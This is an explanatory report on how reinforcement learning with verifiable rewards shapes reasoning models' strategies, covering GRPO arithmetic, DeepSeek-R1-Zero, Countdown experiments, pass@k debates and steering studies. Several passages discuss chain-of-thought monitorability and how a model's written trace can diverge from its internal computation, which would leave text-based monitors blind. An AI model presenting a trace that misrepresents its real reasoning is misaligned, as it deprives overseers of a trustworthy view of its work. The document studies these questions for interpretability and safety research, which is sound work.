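# Interpreting the reasoning strategies that language models learn through reinforcement learning

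## How reasoning models are trained and where their reasoning can happen

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate text before its final answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and an update to the network makes the better attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were the first successful reasoning models trained this way, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the method.

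The intermediate text is called a trace, or chain of thought. It often reads like a person working through a problem on paper, with false starts, corrections and the occasional "wait". The trace may be a record of how the model got its answer, as readers tend to assume, but training does not guarantee this because the reward in the standard method depends only on the answer. The network can also do some of its reasoning in internal numbers that the reader never sees.

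### Two channels for computation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and another component then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The lists that the layers compute are called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine picks one.

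A forward pass is one run of the model from input to next token, and it always goes through the same number of layers. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model studied in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun et al., 2025), has 576 attention heads in 36 layers. It runs through all of them once per token, whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a hard problem.

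The sampled token then joins the input, and the next forward pass reads the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text so far, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append". They compare it to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word each time. Such a person would put intermediate results on the board, but would leave off most of the mental arithmetic behind them, and might use abbreviations that nobody else could follow.

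Computation therefore runs through two channels, the activations and the text. Activations carry information upward through the layers and sideways to later positions. They cannot carry it back down: a result that first appears in layer 30 is out of reach for layer 5, unless the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again at the bottom. From this Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the text at some point. (How much fits into one forward pass is a separate, empirical matter.)

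Levy and colleagues call the text the only thing that persists between forward passes. This is right in the sense that the model could recompute all of its earlier activations from the text, and real systems cache them only to save time. But a later position can use attention to read results that the network computed at earlier positions and never put into words, so the text may not show all of the reasoning.

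Activations can also hold far more information than text. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, while the activations at one position take up 40,960 bits (2,560 numbers of 16 bits each). The second figure measures storage, and nobody knows how much of it the model puts to use. Still, a reasoning trace can only be a very compressed account of the computation that produced it. Some experimental designs remove this bottleneck by feeding activations directly back into the first layer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that reading the text would no longer be enough to monitor the reasoning of such models.

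### One training step

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The usual next step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the final answer determines the reward. Lambert gives the example of a model asked to add up the primes below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final number in a box, and a few lines of code extract that number and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a set of tests checks the answer.

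In each step of RLVR, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker scores them. The update then raises the probability of the better answers and lowers that of the worse ones. The next step uses other problems.

"Better" needs a baseline. The older algorithm, PPO, gets it from a second network, about as large as the model itself, that estimates how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops this second network and compares the answers with each other, as Raschka explains in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. For answer $i$ in a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage is

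$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight samples are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right sample gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update therefore pushes up the probability of each right sample about three times as hard as it pushes down that of each wrong one. GRPO also caps how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy.

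If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. RLVR can therefore improve a base model only if it already gets some answers right. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. More importantly for this report, he also noted that the advantage applies to the whole sample, so every token in a right answer gets the same credit, including the tokens in dead ends and tangents. The reward therefore does not identify which steps led to the answer.

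The formula divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. If one answer in eight is right, it gets +2.65; if four are right, each gets only +1. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves this division out, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. Many implementations also divide each answer's contribution by its length, which favours short right answers, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). By the same arithmetic, a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token. Traces can therefore grow longer during training even if the reasoning does not improve.

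### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early run of this kind, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could find. They prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to using this format. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

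R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew steadily longer, although training did not reward length. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to the model's own adaptation. The length bias in some versions of GRPO could also explain it, but their published objective does not divide by length, so this explanation applies only if the training code differed from the formula.

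The run became famous for a passage in which an intermediate version of the model tries to solve an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides twice, arrives at a fourth-degree polynomial, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" before starting over. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign of the model's self-evolution, but others dispute that reading. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that ten reflective words, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as common over the run, and that "wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. However, longer traces contain more words of every kind, and at step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, which they say made the responses jump in length.

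R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. The supplement suggests that this happened because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages and no reward favoured using only one. For the successor, R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language. When they tested this reward on a smaller model, it kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. R1's traces are thus readable partly because training rewarded readability, which right answers did not depend on.

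### A small puzzle, and three ways to read its trace

Competition mathematics is an awkward place to study any of this, so many researchers use a number game called Countdown. The player combines a few given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, chose it because it calls for search and planning but little mathematical knowledge, and because the space of possible moves is small. Suppose the task is to make 38 from 3, 5 and 7, using each number once. An invented trace might run:

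> 3 × 5 = 15, and 15 + 7 = 22. Too low. Try (3 + 5) × 7 = 56. Too high. Go back and keep the 3 for last. 5 × 7 = 35, and 35 + 3 = 38. That works.

In the example trace, the model tries, fails, backtracks and succeeds, and real traces look much the same. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with the R1-Zero recipe, and they print a trace in which the model has to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model tries four combinations that fail, marks each one "(not 28)", and ends on 40 × 14 / 20. On the first line, it gives 40 − 14 as 10. The error did no harm because that attempt also fails with the correct figure. A checker that looks only at the answer would not detect it.

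The text of such a trace could relate to the computation in three ways.

The written reasoning could carry out the search. In that case, the model needs the written 22 and the verdict "too low" to move on, and later forward passes continue from that text. Korbak and colleagues expect text to serve as working memory in this way on hard problems.

A model might also find the answer before it writes any reasoning. Countdown allows at most 108 ways to combine three numbers, so a network might find 5 × 7 + 3 in its activations before it starts to write out the search. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, saw something close to this when they trained the same Qwen model on Countdown. At some points in training, the model skipped the reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When they instructed one of these versions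 to put its thinking into words, it solved 59 of 100 problems, with 169 reasoning flaws in the text. A version that had learned to write long traces solved 98, with 2 flaws. The test is artificial because it makes a model write against its habit, but it shows that text which looks like reasoning can have little to do with how a model normally gets its answers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews work reporting that in larger reasoning models too, activations can be used to predict whether the coming answer will be right before the text has fully spelled out the reasoning.

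Or the text could supply cues and extra computing time, largely regardless of what it says. Each added token gives the network another position at which to compute, and a word like "wait" may switch it into a different mode whether or not it has found an error. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models meaningless filler, such as a fixed list of animal names, in place of a trace. Accuracy on simple synthetic tasks rose by up to 13 percentage points, though some kinds of filler lowered it. Extra computing time cannot fully explain the gain, which in one setting persisted even when the filler positions had no access to the question. Filler also does not replace a real trace. When Gandhi and colleagues prepared a Llama model for Countdown training with placeholder tokens instead of worked reasoning, its accuracy stayed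 at about 30–35%, no better than without them, while examples of backtracking brought large gains.

A single trace can combine these relations. A model might spend three lines searching in writing, then find the answer internally and fill the rest of the trace with checks that no longer affect the answer.

### What an explanation of a strategy should do

An internal strategy is the procedure a model's computation follows to get from problem to answer, whether or not the text describes it. Gandhi and colleagues found that early in training, their Qwen model wrote out its checks, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it only listed one attempt after another and stopped at the right one. The network must still compare each result with the target to stop there, but the text no longer shows the comparison.

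Even a trace that contains only correct and useful intermediate results may not reveal the procedure that produced them. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that writes out the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), computing each from the ones before it. The program needs these written numbers, but they do not reveal the rule it uses. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would work just as well, but a reader who took the written numbers literally would misread every one.

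An explanation should predict what the model does on new problems, as well as fit the traces that suggested it. Suppose someone claims that the Countdown model looks for a product close to the target and then adjusts. That fits making 38 from 3, 5 and 7, where the model can multiply 5 by 7 to get 35 and then add 3. It also predicts that the model will have trouble making 28 from 20, 14 and 40, where the solution 14 × 40 / 20 goes through 560.

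It should also predict the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to the text or the activations. If we change the written 35 to 36 in the last line of the puzzle, a model that searches in its written text should arrive at 39 and reject it. A model that had its answer from the start may well still report success.

Lee and colleagues made a prediction of this sort about activations. They reasoned that the model must check each attempt against the target number in the prompt, and found 33 attention heads that put at least a tenth of their attention on that number when an attempt succeeds. When they switched these heads off, the model stopped recognising correct solutions. Switching off as few as three heads was enough to produce the effect, but a different scoring method picked out a different small set, so they describe the heads as a critical component and not the full circuit. Countdown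 also makes this kind of analysis easier than most tasks would, because the prompt contains the number to check against.

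## What reinforcement learning changes in a model

Suppose a base model solves a certain kind of problem with one of two strategies. It uses the first in 10% of its samples and gets 90% of those right, and it uses the second in the other 90% and gets 60% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 63%. RLVR rewards right answers, so training should shift the mix towards the first strategy. A short calculation gives the size of the shift. It also shows that the reward does not directly favour a strategy that the model's written text describes accurately.

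### A calculation with two strategies

Let $q_i$ be the share of strategy $i$ in the base model, $p_i$ its share after training, and $s_i$ its success rate. Assume for now that training changes the shares and leaves the success rates alone. Training with a penalty for leaving the base model then maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i s_i \;-\; \beta \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first sum is the accuracy. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new shares have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. At the best mix, shifting a little probability from one strategy to another brings no gain, so $s_i - \beta \ln(p_i/q_i)$ must be the same for every strategy. Solving for $p_i$ gives

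$$p_i \propto q_i \, e^{s_i/\beta}$$

Each strategy's new share is proportional to its old share times exp(success rate / β). With β = 0.1, the better strategy gets a weight of 0.1 × e⁹ ≈ 810 and the worse one 0.9 × e⁶ ≈ 363. The better strategy therefore rises from 10% to 810/1,173, or about 69%, and overall accuracy rises from 63% to about 81%, even though the model has not improved at either strategy.

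For any two strategies, the formula implies

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{q_1}{q_2}\, e^{(s_1 - s_2)/\beta}$$

If the two strategies succeed equally often, the exponent is zero and they keep their old ratio. Suppose one strategy searches for the answer in writing, while the other finds it in the activations and then writes out a search it did not need. If both are right 80% of the time and the base model uses them in a ratio of 30 to 70, the best mix after training is still 30 to 70. The formula has no term for whether the text matches the computation, so the reward can favour a trace that does only indirectly, when writing out the real steps makes a right answer more likely. That may well happen on hard problems, where the model needs the text as working memory.

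### Pattern selection in trained models

*On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) proves the same formula for RLVR and compares it with what happens in training. The tasks were a simplified Countdown with only addition and subtraction, long arithmetic expressions, and problems modelled on hard competition questions. For most of the tasks, another language model sorted the responses into patterns, such as checking after every step or only at the end. To measure how well a pattern works, the researchers gave the model the opening of a response that followed the pattern and let it write the rest.

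After training, the models used the more successful patterns more often and the less successful ones less often. The success rate of each pattern sometimes hardly changed, most clearly on Countdown. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*, the version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, adds an analysis of single tokens. It reports that training acts mainly on a small set of critical tokens, which shifts the mix of patterns.

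These patterns are categories of text, so two responses with the same pattern could still come from different internal strategies. Chen and colleagues also caution that using a language model to sort responses into these patterns needs further validation.

The formula describes the best possible mix of strategies, but training may take a very long time to reach it. Chen and colleagues study this with a simplified model in which each strategy has its own adjustable score and there is no penalty for drift. A strategy's score rises at the rate $p_i(s_i - A)$, where $A$ is the current overall accuracy. A rare strategy has a small $p_i$, so its score rises slowly even if the strategy is excellent.

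A model might use three strategies with shares of 5%, 70% and 25%, as in an example from the paper. If their success rates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, overall accuracy is 0.49. Each strategy's score changes at a rate equal to its share times the gap between its success rate and overall accuracy. The best strategy's score therefore rises at 0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 0.02, and the second best's at 0.70 × 0.11 ≈ 0.08. At first the best strategy even loses share. Chen and colleagues prove that this phase eventually ends, but their upper bound on its length grows extremely fast as the best strategy becomes rarer in the base model. They offer this as a reason why RLVR often does little for weak base models, and why it helps to train the model to imitate good worked solutions first.

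The same rate also qualifies the result about equal success. Without a penalty, if two strategies are equally good and both beat the average, the ratio of the more common one to the other grows, whether or not the more common one's text is true.

The assumption of fixed success rates fails in some experiments. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic in a small number system with scrambled symbols. In some problems the model had to apply a series of operations to a known number, and in others it had to recover the starting number from the result. The worked solutions went either forwards through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the end, which suits the second.

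The worked solutions covered problems with 2 to 5 steps. The researchers then ran GRPO, either on problems of the same length or on longer ones, and tested all models on 6 to 9 steps:

| Strategies in the worked solutions | Before GRPO | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

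The model that had seen both strategies learned within about 40 training steps to use the one that suits each problem, so selection need not end with one strategy for every problem. But selection does not account for all of the gain. The backward-only model had no other strategy to select, yet its accuracy on problems that suit backward reasoning rose from 38.9% to 96.0%. It improved at the strategy it already had only when the training problems were harder than the worked examples.

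In a variant where 90% of the training problems had a known start, about 90% of the responses ended up using forward reasoning. A habit can therefore become more common because the training problems happen to call for it, and this may also be true of the reflective words that spread during R1-Zero's training.

### The dispute over new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can give a model abilities that its base model lacks, and much of the disagreement concerns a measure called pass@k. A model gets k attempts at each problem, and pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem that the model solves on average once in a hundred samples thus has a 1% chance of being solved at k = 1 and a 92% chance at k = 256. Large values of k therefore reveal solutions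 that the model can produce but rarely does.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the models they were trained from overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. During one training run, accuracy at k = 1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

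When k is large, a model may get credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On one benchmark of school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results follow the same pattern, and guessing almost never works there because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

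The claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning paths has weaker support. The trained model's responses were about as predictable under the base model as the base model's own most likely responses, but this check covered only two problems, with 16 responses each.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate traces generated by a stronger one, instead raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

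Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, measured how many different traces models write by drawing 256 samples per problem, grouping those with similar wording, and counting the groups among right and wrong answers. (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, here means distillation.) On the 2024 competition problems, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters produced an average of 4.4 groups of right traces and 88.2 groups of wrong ones. The averages were 3.3 and 46.1 after reinforcement learning, and 22.2 and 82.2 after distillation. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave 22.5 groups of right traces and only 22.6 of wrong ones.

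The number of wrong groups falls partly because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to sort. The fall in right groups is more informative, because the trained model has more right answers but writes them in fewer ways. In a programming test with larger models, the number of right groups dropped from 23.6 to 5.8. However, the method compares strings of characters, so it measures variety of wording, and two differently worded traces may use the same strategy.

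Selection would explain these results. The model comes to use a strategy less if it fails on most training problems, and can then no longer solve the few problems that require it.

Pass@k cannot show that an ability was absent from the base model. A solution that turns up once in a million samples has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, and a language model gives almost every text a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond its base model's abilities. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of prolonged training, ProRL, that reports solutions missing from the base model's output.

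### Building new steps out of old ones

The best evidence that RLVR can produce something new comes from an experiment where the researchers knew everything the model had seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a language of 20 symbols with rules that expand a symbol into a longer string. The task is to apply the rules in reverse until a long string is reduced to a single symbol. The researchers first trained a small transformer of roughly 40 million parameters to continue random chains of single rule applications. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding any response that had the right format and ended on the right symbol. The reward did not depend on whether the intermediate steps obeyed the rules, but the researchers could check every step.

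Responses could have at most 256 tokens, so the ordinary solution, which works through one rule at a time, did not fit for the harder problems. The base model made 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups and solved none of them. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

The traces show that the model did this by learning to merge rules. Early in training, the successful responses mostly applied one rule at a time. Later, the model began to combine rules into one step. For example, if the rules allow *ae* to become *c* and *bc* to become *a*, the ordinary route from *bae* to *a* has two steps, *bae* → *bc* → *a*, but the trained model wrote *bae* → *a* directly. Merged steps outnumbered single-rule steps from about iteration 12,500. By the end of training, most merged steps repeated merges from earlier checkpoints, so the model had built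 up a stock of reusable shortcuts.

This result would not meet a stricter definition of "new ability," because the difficulty comes from the token limit, and a base model with more room might solve many of these problems the long way. The experiment does show that training produced operations that never appeared as single steps in the earlier data. Pressure to be brief can also make a correct trace less informative, because each merged step leaves out an intermediate result. The model no longer writes *bc*, for example, so whatever that result contributed must now be computed inside the network or is no longer needed.

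The model learned valid shortcuts even though invalid ones could earn the same reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO compares answers to the same problem. In the group from the previous section, two right samples had +1.73 each and six wrong ones had −0.58 each. If an invalid shortcut appears in one right sample and four wrong ones, its total is 1.73 − 4 × 0.58 ≈ −0.58, so training makes the shortcut less likely even though it occurred in a right answer. The researchers also trained models to imitate their own successful responses, including any invalid shortcuts in them, and those models kept producing many invalid steps.

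By the same arithmetic, training gives no net reinforcement to a feature that is equally common in right and wrong answers. If the feature appears in one of the two right samples and three of the six wrong ones, the total is zero. Text that neither helps nor hurts the answer would be one such feature.

A follow-up trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits. The researchers first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, then ran GRPO. In four groups of 40 circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one valid merged step. On 7 of 9 suitable circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a simplification that nobody had demonstrated and that the training problems had never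 required. It had therefore learned more than a list of rewarded strings, although this simplification closely resembled the ones that training did require.

Whether this works seems to depend on the model's training data before reinforcement learning. When Abdulsalam and colleagues changed that data so that reductions were just as frequent but rarely followed one another, the merged steps mostly did not appear. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar limit in their arithmetic task, which required solving several linked problems in a row. GRPO produced large gains if the worked examples had included pairs of linked problems, but none if they had included only single problems.

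Hu and colleagues propose an explanation for the conflicting results: reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only if the model already has the basic skills. This fits much of the evidence, but in the arithmetic task the model had the separate skills and still could not learn to link them. It may never have solved a linked problem during training, in which case GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce. In both experiments, the model needed some practice at chaining steps before reinforcement learning could teach it longer chains.

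### Changes in the weights and attention heads

A limited change to the network can make a trained model behave very differently from its base model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven algorithms, only 5–30% of the weights changed appreciably. These weights were spread over nearly all parts of the network, and the sets that changed in runs with different data or algorithms overlapped far more than chance would predict. *The Path Not Taken* likewise reports that updates to a given pretrained model fall in the same regions from run to run, so the location of the changes depends heavily on the starting model.

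Researchers can split the change that reinforcement learning makes to a weight matrix into independent components and rank them by size. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes have nearly as many components as the matrices allow. Yet *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest component recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. Both findings can be true if most components do little for accuracy. Neither identifies the procedure that the changed weights carry out, and a small change in the right place could switch the model to a very different procedure.

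The output changes in few places too. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot team, reports that the trained and base models give almost the same probabilities for most tokens. When the researchers let the base model write but inserted a small fraction of tokens from the trained model, they recovered the gains of training. Replacing a few of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices brought performance back to the base level. So the base model can carry out most of the steps if a few decisions are made for it, as one would expect if training mainly selects among behaviors the model already has.

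Training also changes which attention heads take part in reasoning. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) traces the circuits involved and finds specialized heads that emerge during post-training. Distillation keeps adding such heads, and they remain stable. GRPO activates relatively few heads, and some become inactive again as the reward fluctuates. The heads that emerge under GRPO are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only changes how often existing text patterns appear. However, a head can take on a new role by reusing information that the network already computed.

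### Steering a base model into reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model without changing any weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few learned features, to sort the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 categories. For each category they trained a steering vector, a direction added to the base model's activations to make the corresponding behaviour more likely.

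During a test, the base model and the reasoning model run side by side, and the base model continues until the two disagree on the next token. The reasoning model's activations then determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model. This hybrid closed on average 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 11% for four distilled models.

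The fairest comparison in these data is between two reasoning models that started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by distillation. On 500 competition problems, the base model scored 61%. The reinforcement learning model scored 95.8% and its hybrid 81.8%, while the distilled model scored 97.5% and its hybrid 66.4%. Both reasoning models outscored the base model by similar margins, so a smaller gap does not explain why the reinforcement learning model's hybrid did better.

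Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation adds or changes operations. Control experiments support part of this. Recovery fell from about 77% to 20–28% when the categories were chosen at random, and the hybrid did worse than the base model when random directions replaced the trained vectors. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering was also applied to only 5–12% of tokens.

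The claim that "base models know how to reason" still goes somewhat beyond what the experiment shows. The vectors were trained on the reasoning model's own next tokens, and the reasoning model still decides when and where to steer. The hybrid shows that the base model can carry out useful steps when the reasoning model directs it, but not that the base model has the strategy itself. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result for distilled models could also reflect a weakness in how they trained the vectors.

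In an earlier study, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined a single operation, backtracking. They fed the traces of a reasoning model to its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. To get a direction, they recorded the base model's activations shortly before each point where the trace backtracks and subtracted the average activation. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but adding it to the base model had no such effect.

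The base model therefore already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and training connected it to the behaviour. It is still unclear what the model is representing. The direction does not simply make the word "wait" more likely, and it is active in many places where no backtracking follows. Ward and colleagues think it is one part of a larger mechanism.

Their reasoning model was distilled, so the study is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. When Venhoff and colleagues tested the same pair of models, their steering recovered essentially none of the gap. Both results are consistent with the base model having a usable signal but lacking the connections that turn it into reasoning behaviour.

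### Following features through training

Most studies compare a model before and after training, but Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, followed the features inside three small models through a series of GRPO checkpoints. The models learned Tic-Tac-Toe, which is simple enough for a program to work out the best move in every position. When made to use the required answer format, the untrained models found the best move in at most 8% of positions. The trained models found it in 27–76%, depending on the model and setting.

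Nagar and Tan then asked which properties of the board dominate the models' activations. They reduced the sparse-autoencoder reconstructions to a few dimensions and measured how cleanly boards with different labels separate along the main axis, using the F-statistic, which compares differences between groups with differences within them. In a middle layer of the best model, the F-statistic for whose turn it is fell from 5,285 to 316 over training, while the one for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. The F-statistic for the strategic situation, such as having to block a threat, rose from 82 to 194, and the one for the board's symmetry class stayed negligible.

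It is easy to tell from the prompt whose turn it is and how far the game has progressed, so Nagar and Tan argue that GRPO mainly reorganized information already explicit in the input, and that the models did not develop strategic reasoning. Some behavioural tests support this view. The models chose corresponding moves on rotated or mirrored boards only about 57% of the time, whether or not they had trained on those boards. The best model's accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the researchers drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words.

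The internal evidence is less conclusive than it sounds. A property can matter for the choice of move without dominating the activations, and the signal for the strategic situation more than doubled. A model that finds the best move in up to three-quarters of positions must be using some information about threats, even if it does so through many local rules. A clear internal signal also need not affect behaviour. Impossible boards could be distinguished perfectly from legal ones using the activations, yet the models still played ordinary moves on the impossible boards.

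### What may not carry over to larger models

Much of this evidence comes from small models. The Tic-Tac-Toe models have 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the arithmetic model has 1.5 billion. The model that learned to merge steps is smaller still, though its follow-up has 4 billion. Ward and colleagues studied a single model with 8 billion parameters. Matsutani and colleagues studied models with up to 14 billion, while Yue and colleagues, like Venhoff and colleagues, went up to 32 billion. Frontier models also train on a much wider range of tasks, often with tools and over many turns, so they have opportunities to learn things they could not learn from a single maths problem.

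The arithmetic of selection applies to models of any size if its assumptions hold, but the claim that training adds little beyond selection is less certain. In the data from Venhoff and colleagues, steering recovered 83–95% of the gap on the 500 competition problems for the two smallest models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 50–60% for the two largest. Recovery did not show this decline on easier school problems. The evidence comes from only four models, but it suggests that on harder problems, larger models may learn things in training that a few steering vectors cannot reproduce.

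## Classifying strategies from the written trace

The easiest way to study a reasoning model's strategy is to read what it writes. This requires no access to weights or activations, and a second language model can do the reading, so the method works even on a million traces. A researcher splits each trace into steps, labels each step as, for example, "plan", "compute", "check" or "backtrack", and counts the labels or records which ones tend to follow each other.

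### Labelling the Countdown trace

With one label per step, the invented trace for making 38 from 3, 5 and 7 looks like this:

| Step | Text | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 × 5 = 15, and 15 + 7 = 22. | compute |
| 2 | Too low. | check |
| 3 | Try (3 + 5) × 7 = 56. | compute |
| 4 | Too high. | check |
| 5 | Go back | backtrack |
| 6 | and keep the 3 for last. | plan |
| 7 | 5 × 7 = 35, and 35 + 3 = 38. | compute |
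| 8 | That works. | check |

The trace has three computations, three checks, one backtrack and one plan. We turn it into a graph by drawing an arrow from each step's label to the next step's label. Three arrows run from "compute" to "check". One arrow leads directly from "check" back to "compute", and another path returns through "backtrack" and "plan". Loops like these are typical of search, and a trace that went straight to the answer would have none.

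Some labels are judgement calls. Step 3 implicitly drops the first attempt, so it could also be called a backtrack. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) count a step as backtracking only if it reverses course, not if it merely moves on to the next computation. A looser rule would double the number of backtracks in this trace.

Changes in wording can distort the counts much more. If our model listed its attempts without comment, as Gandhi and colleagues saw Qwen do late in training, we would count three computations and no checks in its trace, even though the model would still be checking.

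### Four habits that help a model learn

The best-known set of labels, from Gandhi and colleagues, covers four habits. Verification means checking a result, and backtracking means giving up an approach that fails. In subgoal setting, the model names an intermediate target before working towards it. In backward chaining, it reasons from the goal to the inputs, for example by looking for a number that divides a target of 75. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) reports that other studies have since adopted these labels.

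The researchers wanted to know why some models gain much more from reinforcement learning than others. They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown in the same way for 250 steps. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the four habits in the traces. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before training, and its accuracy rose during training as checking and backtracking became more common.

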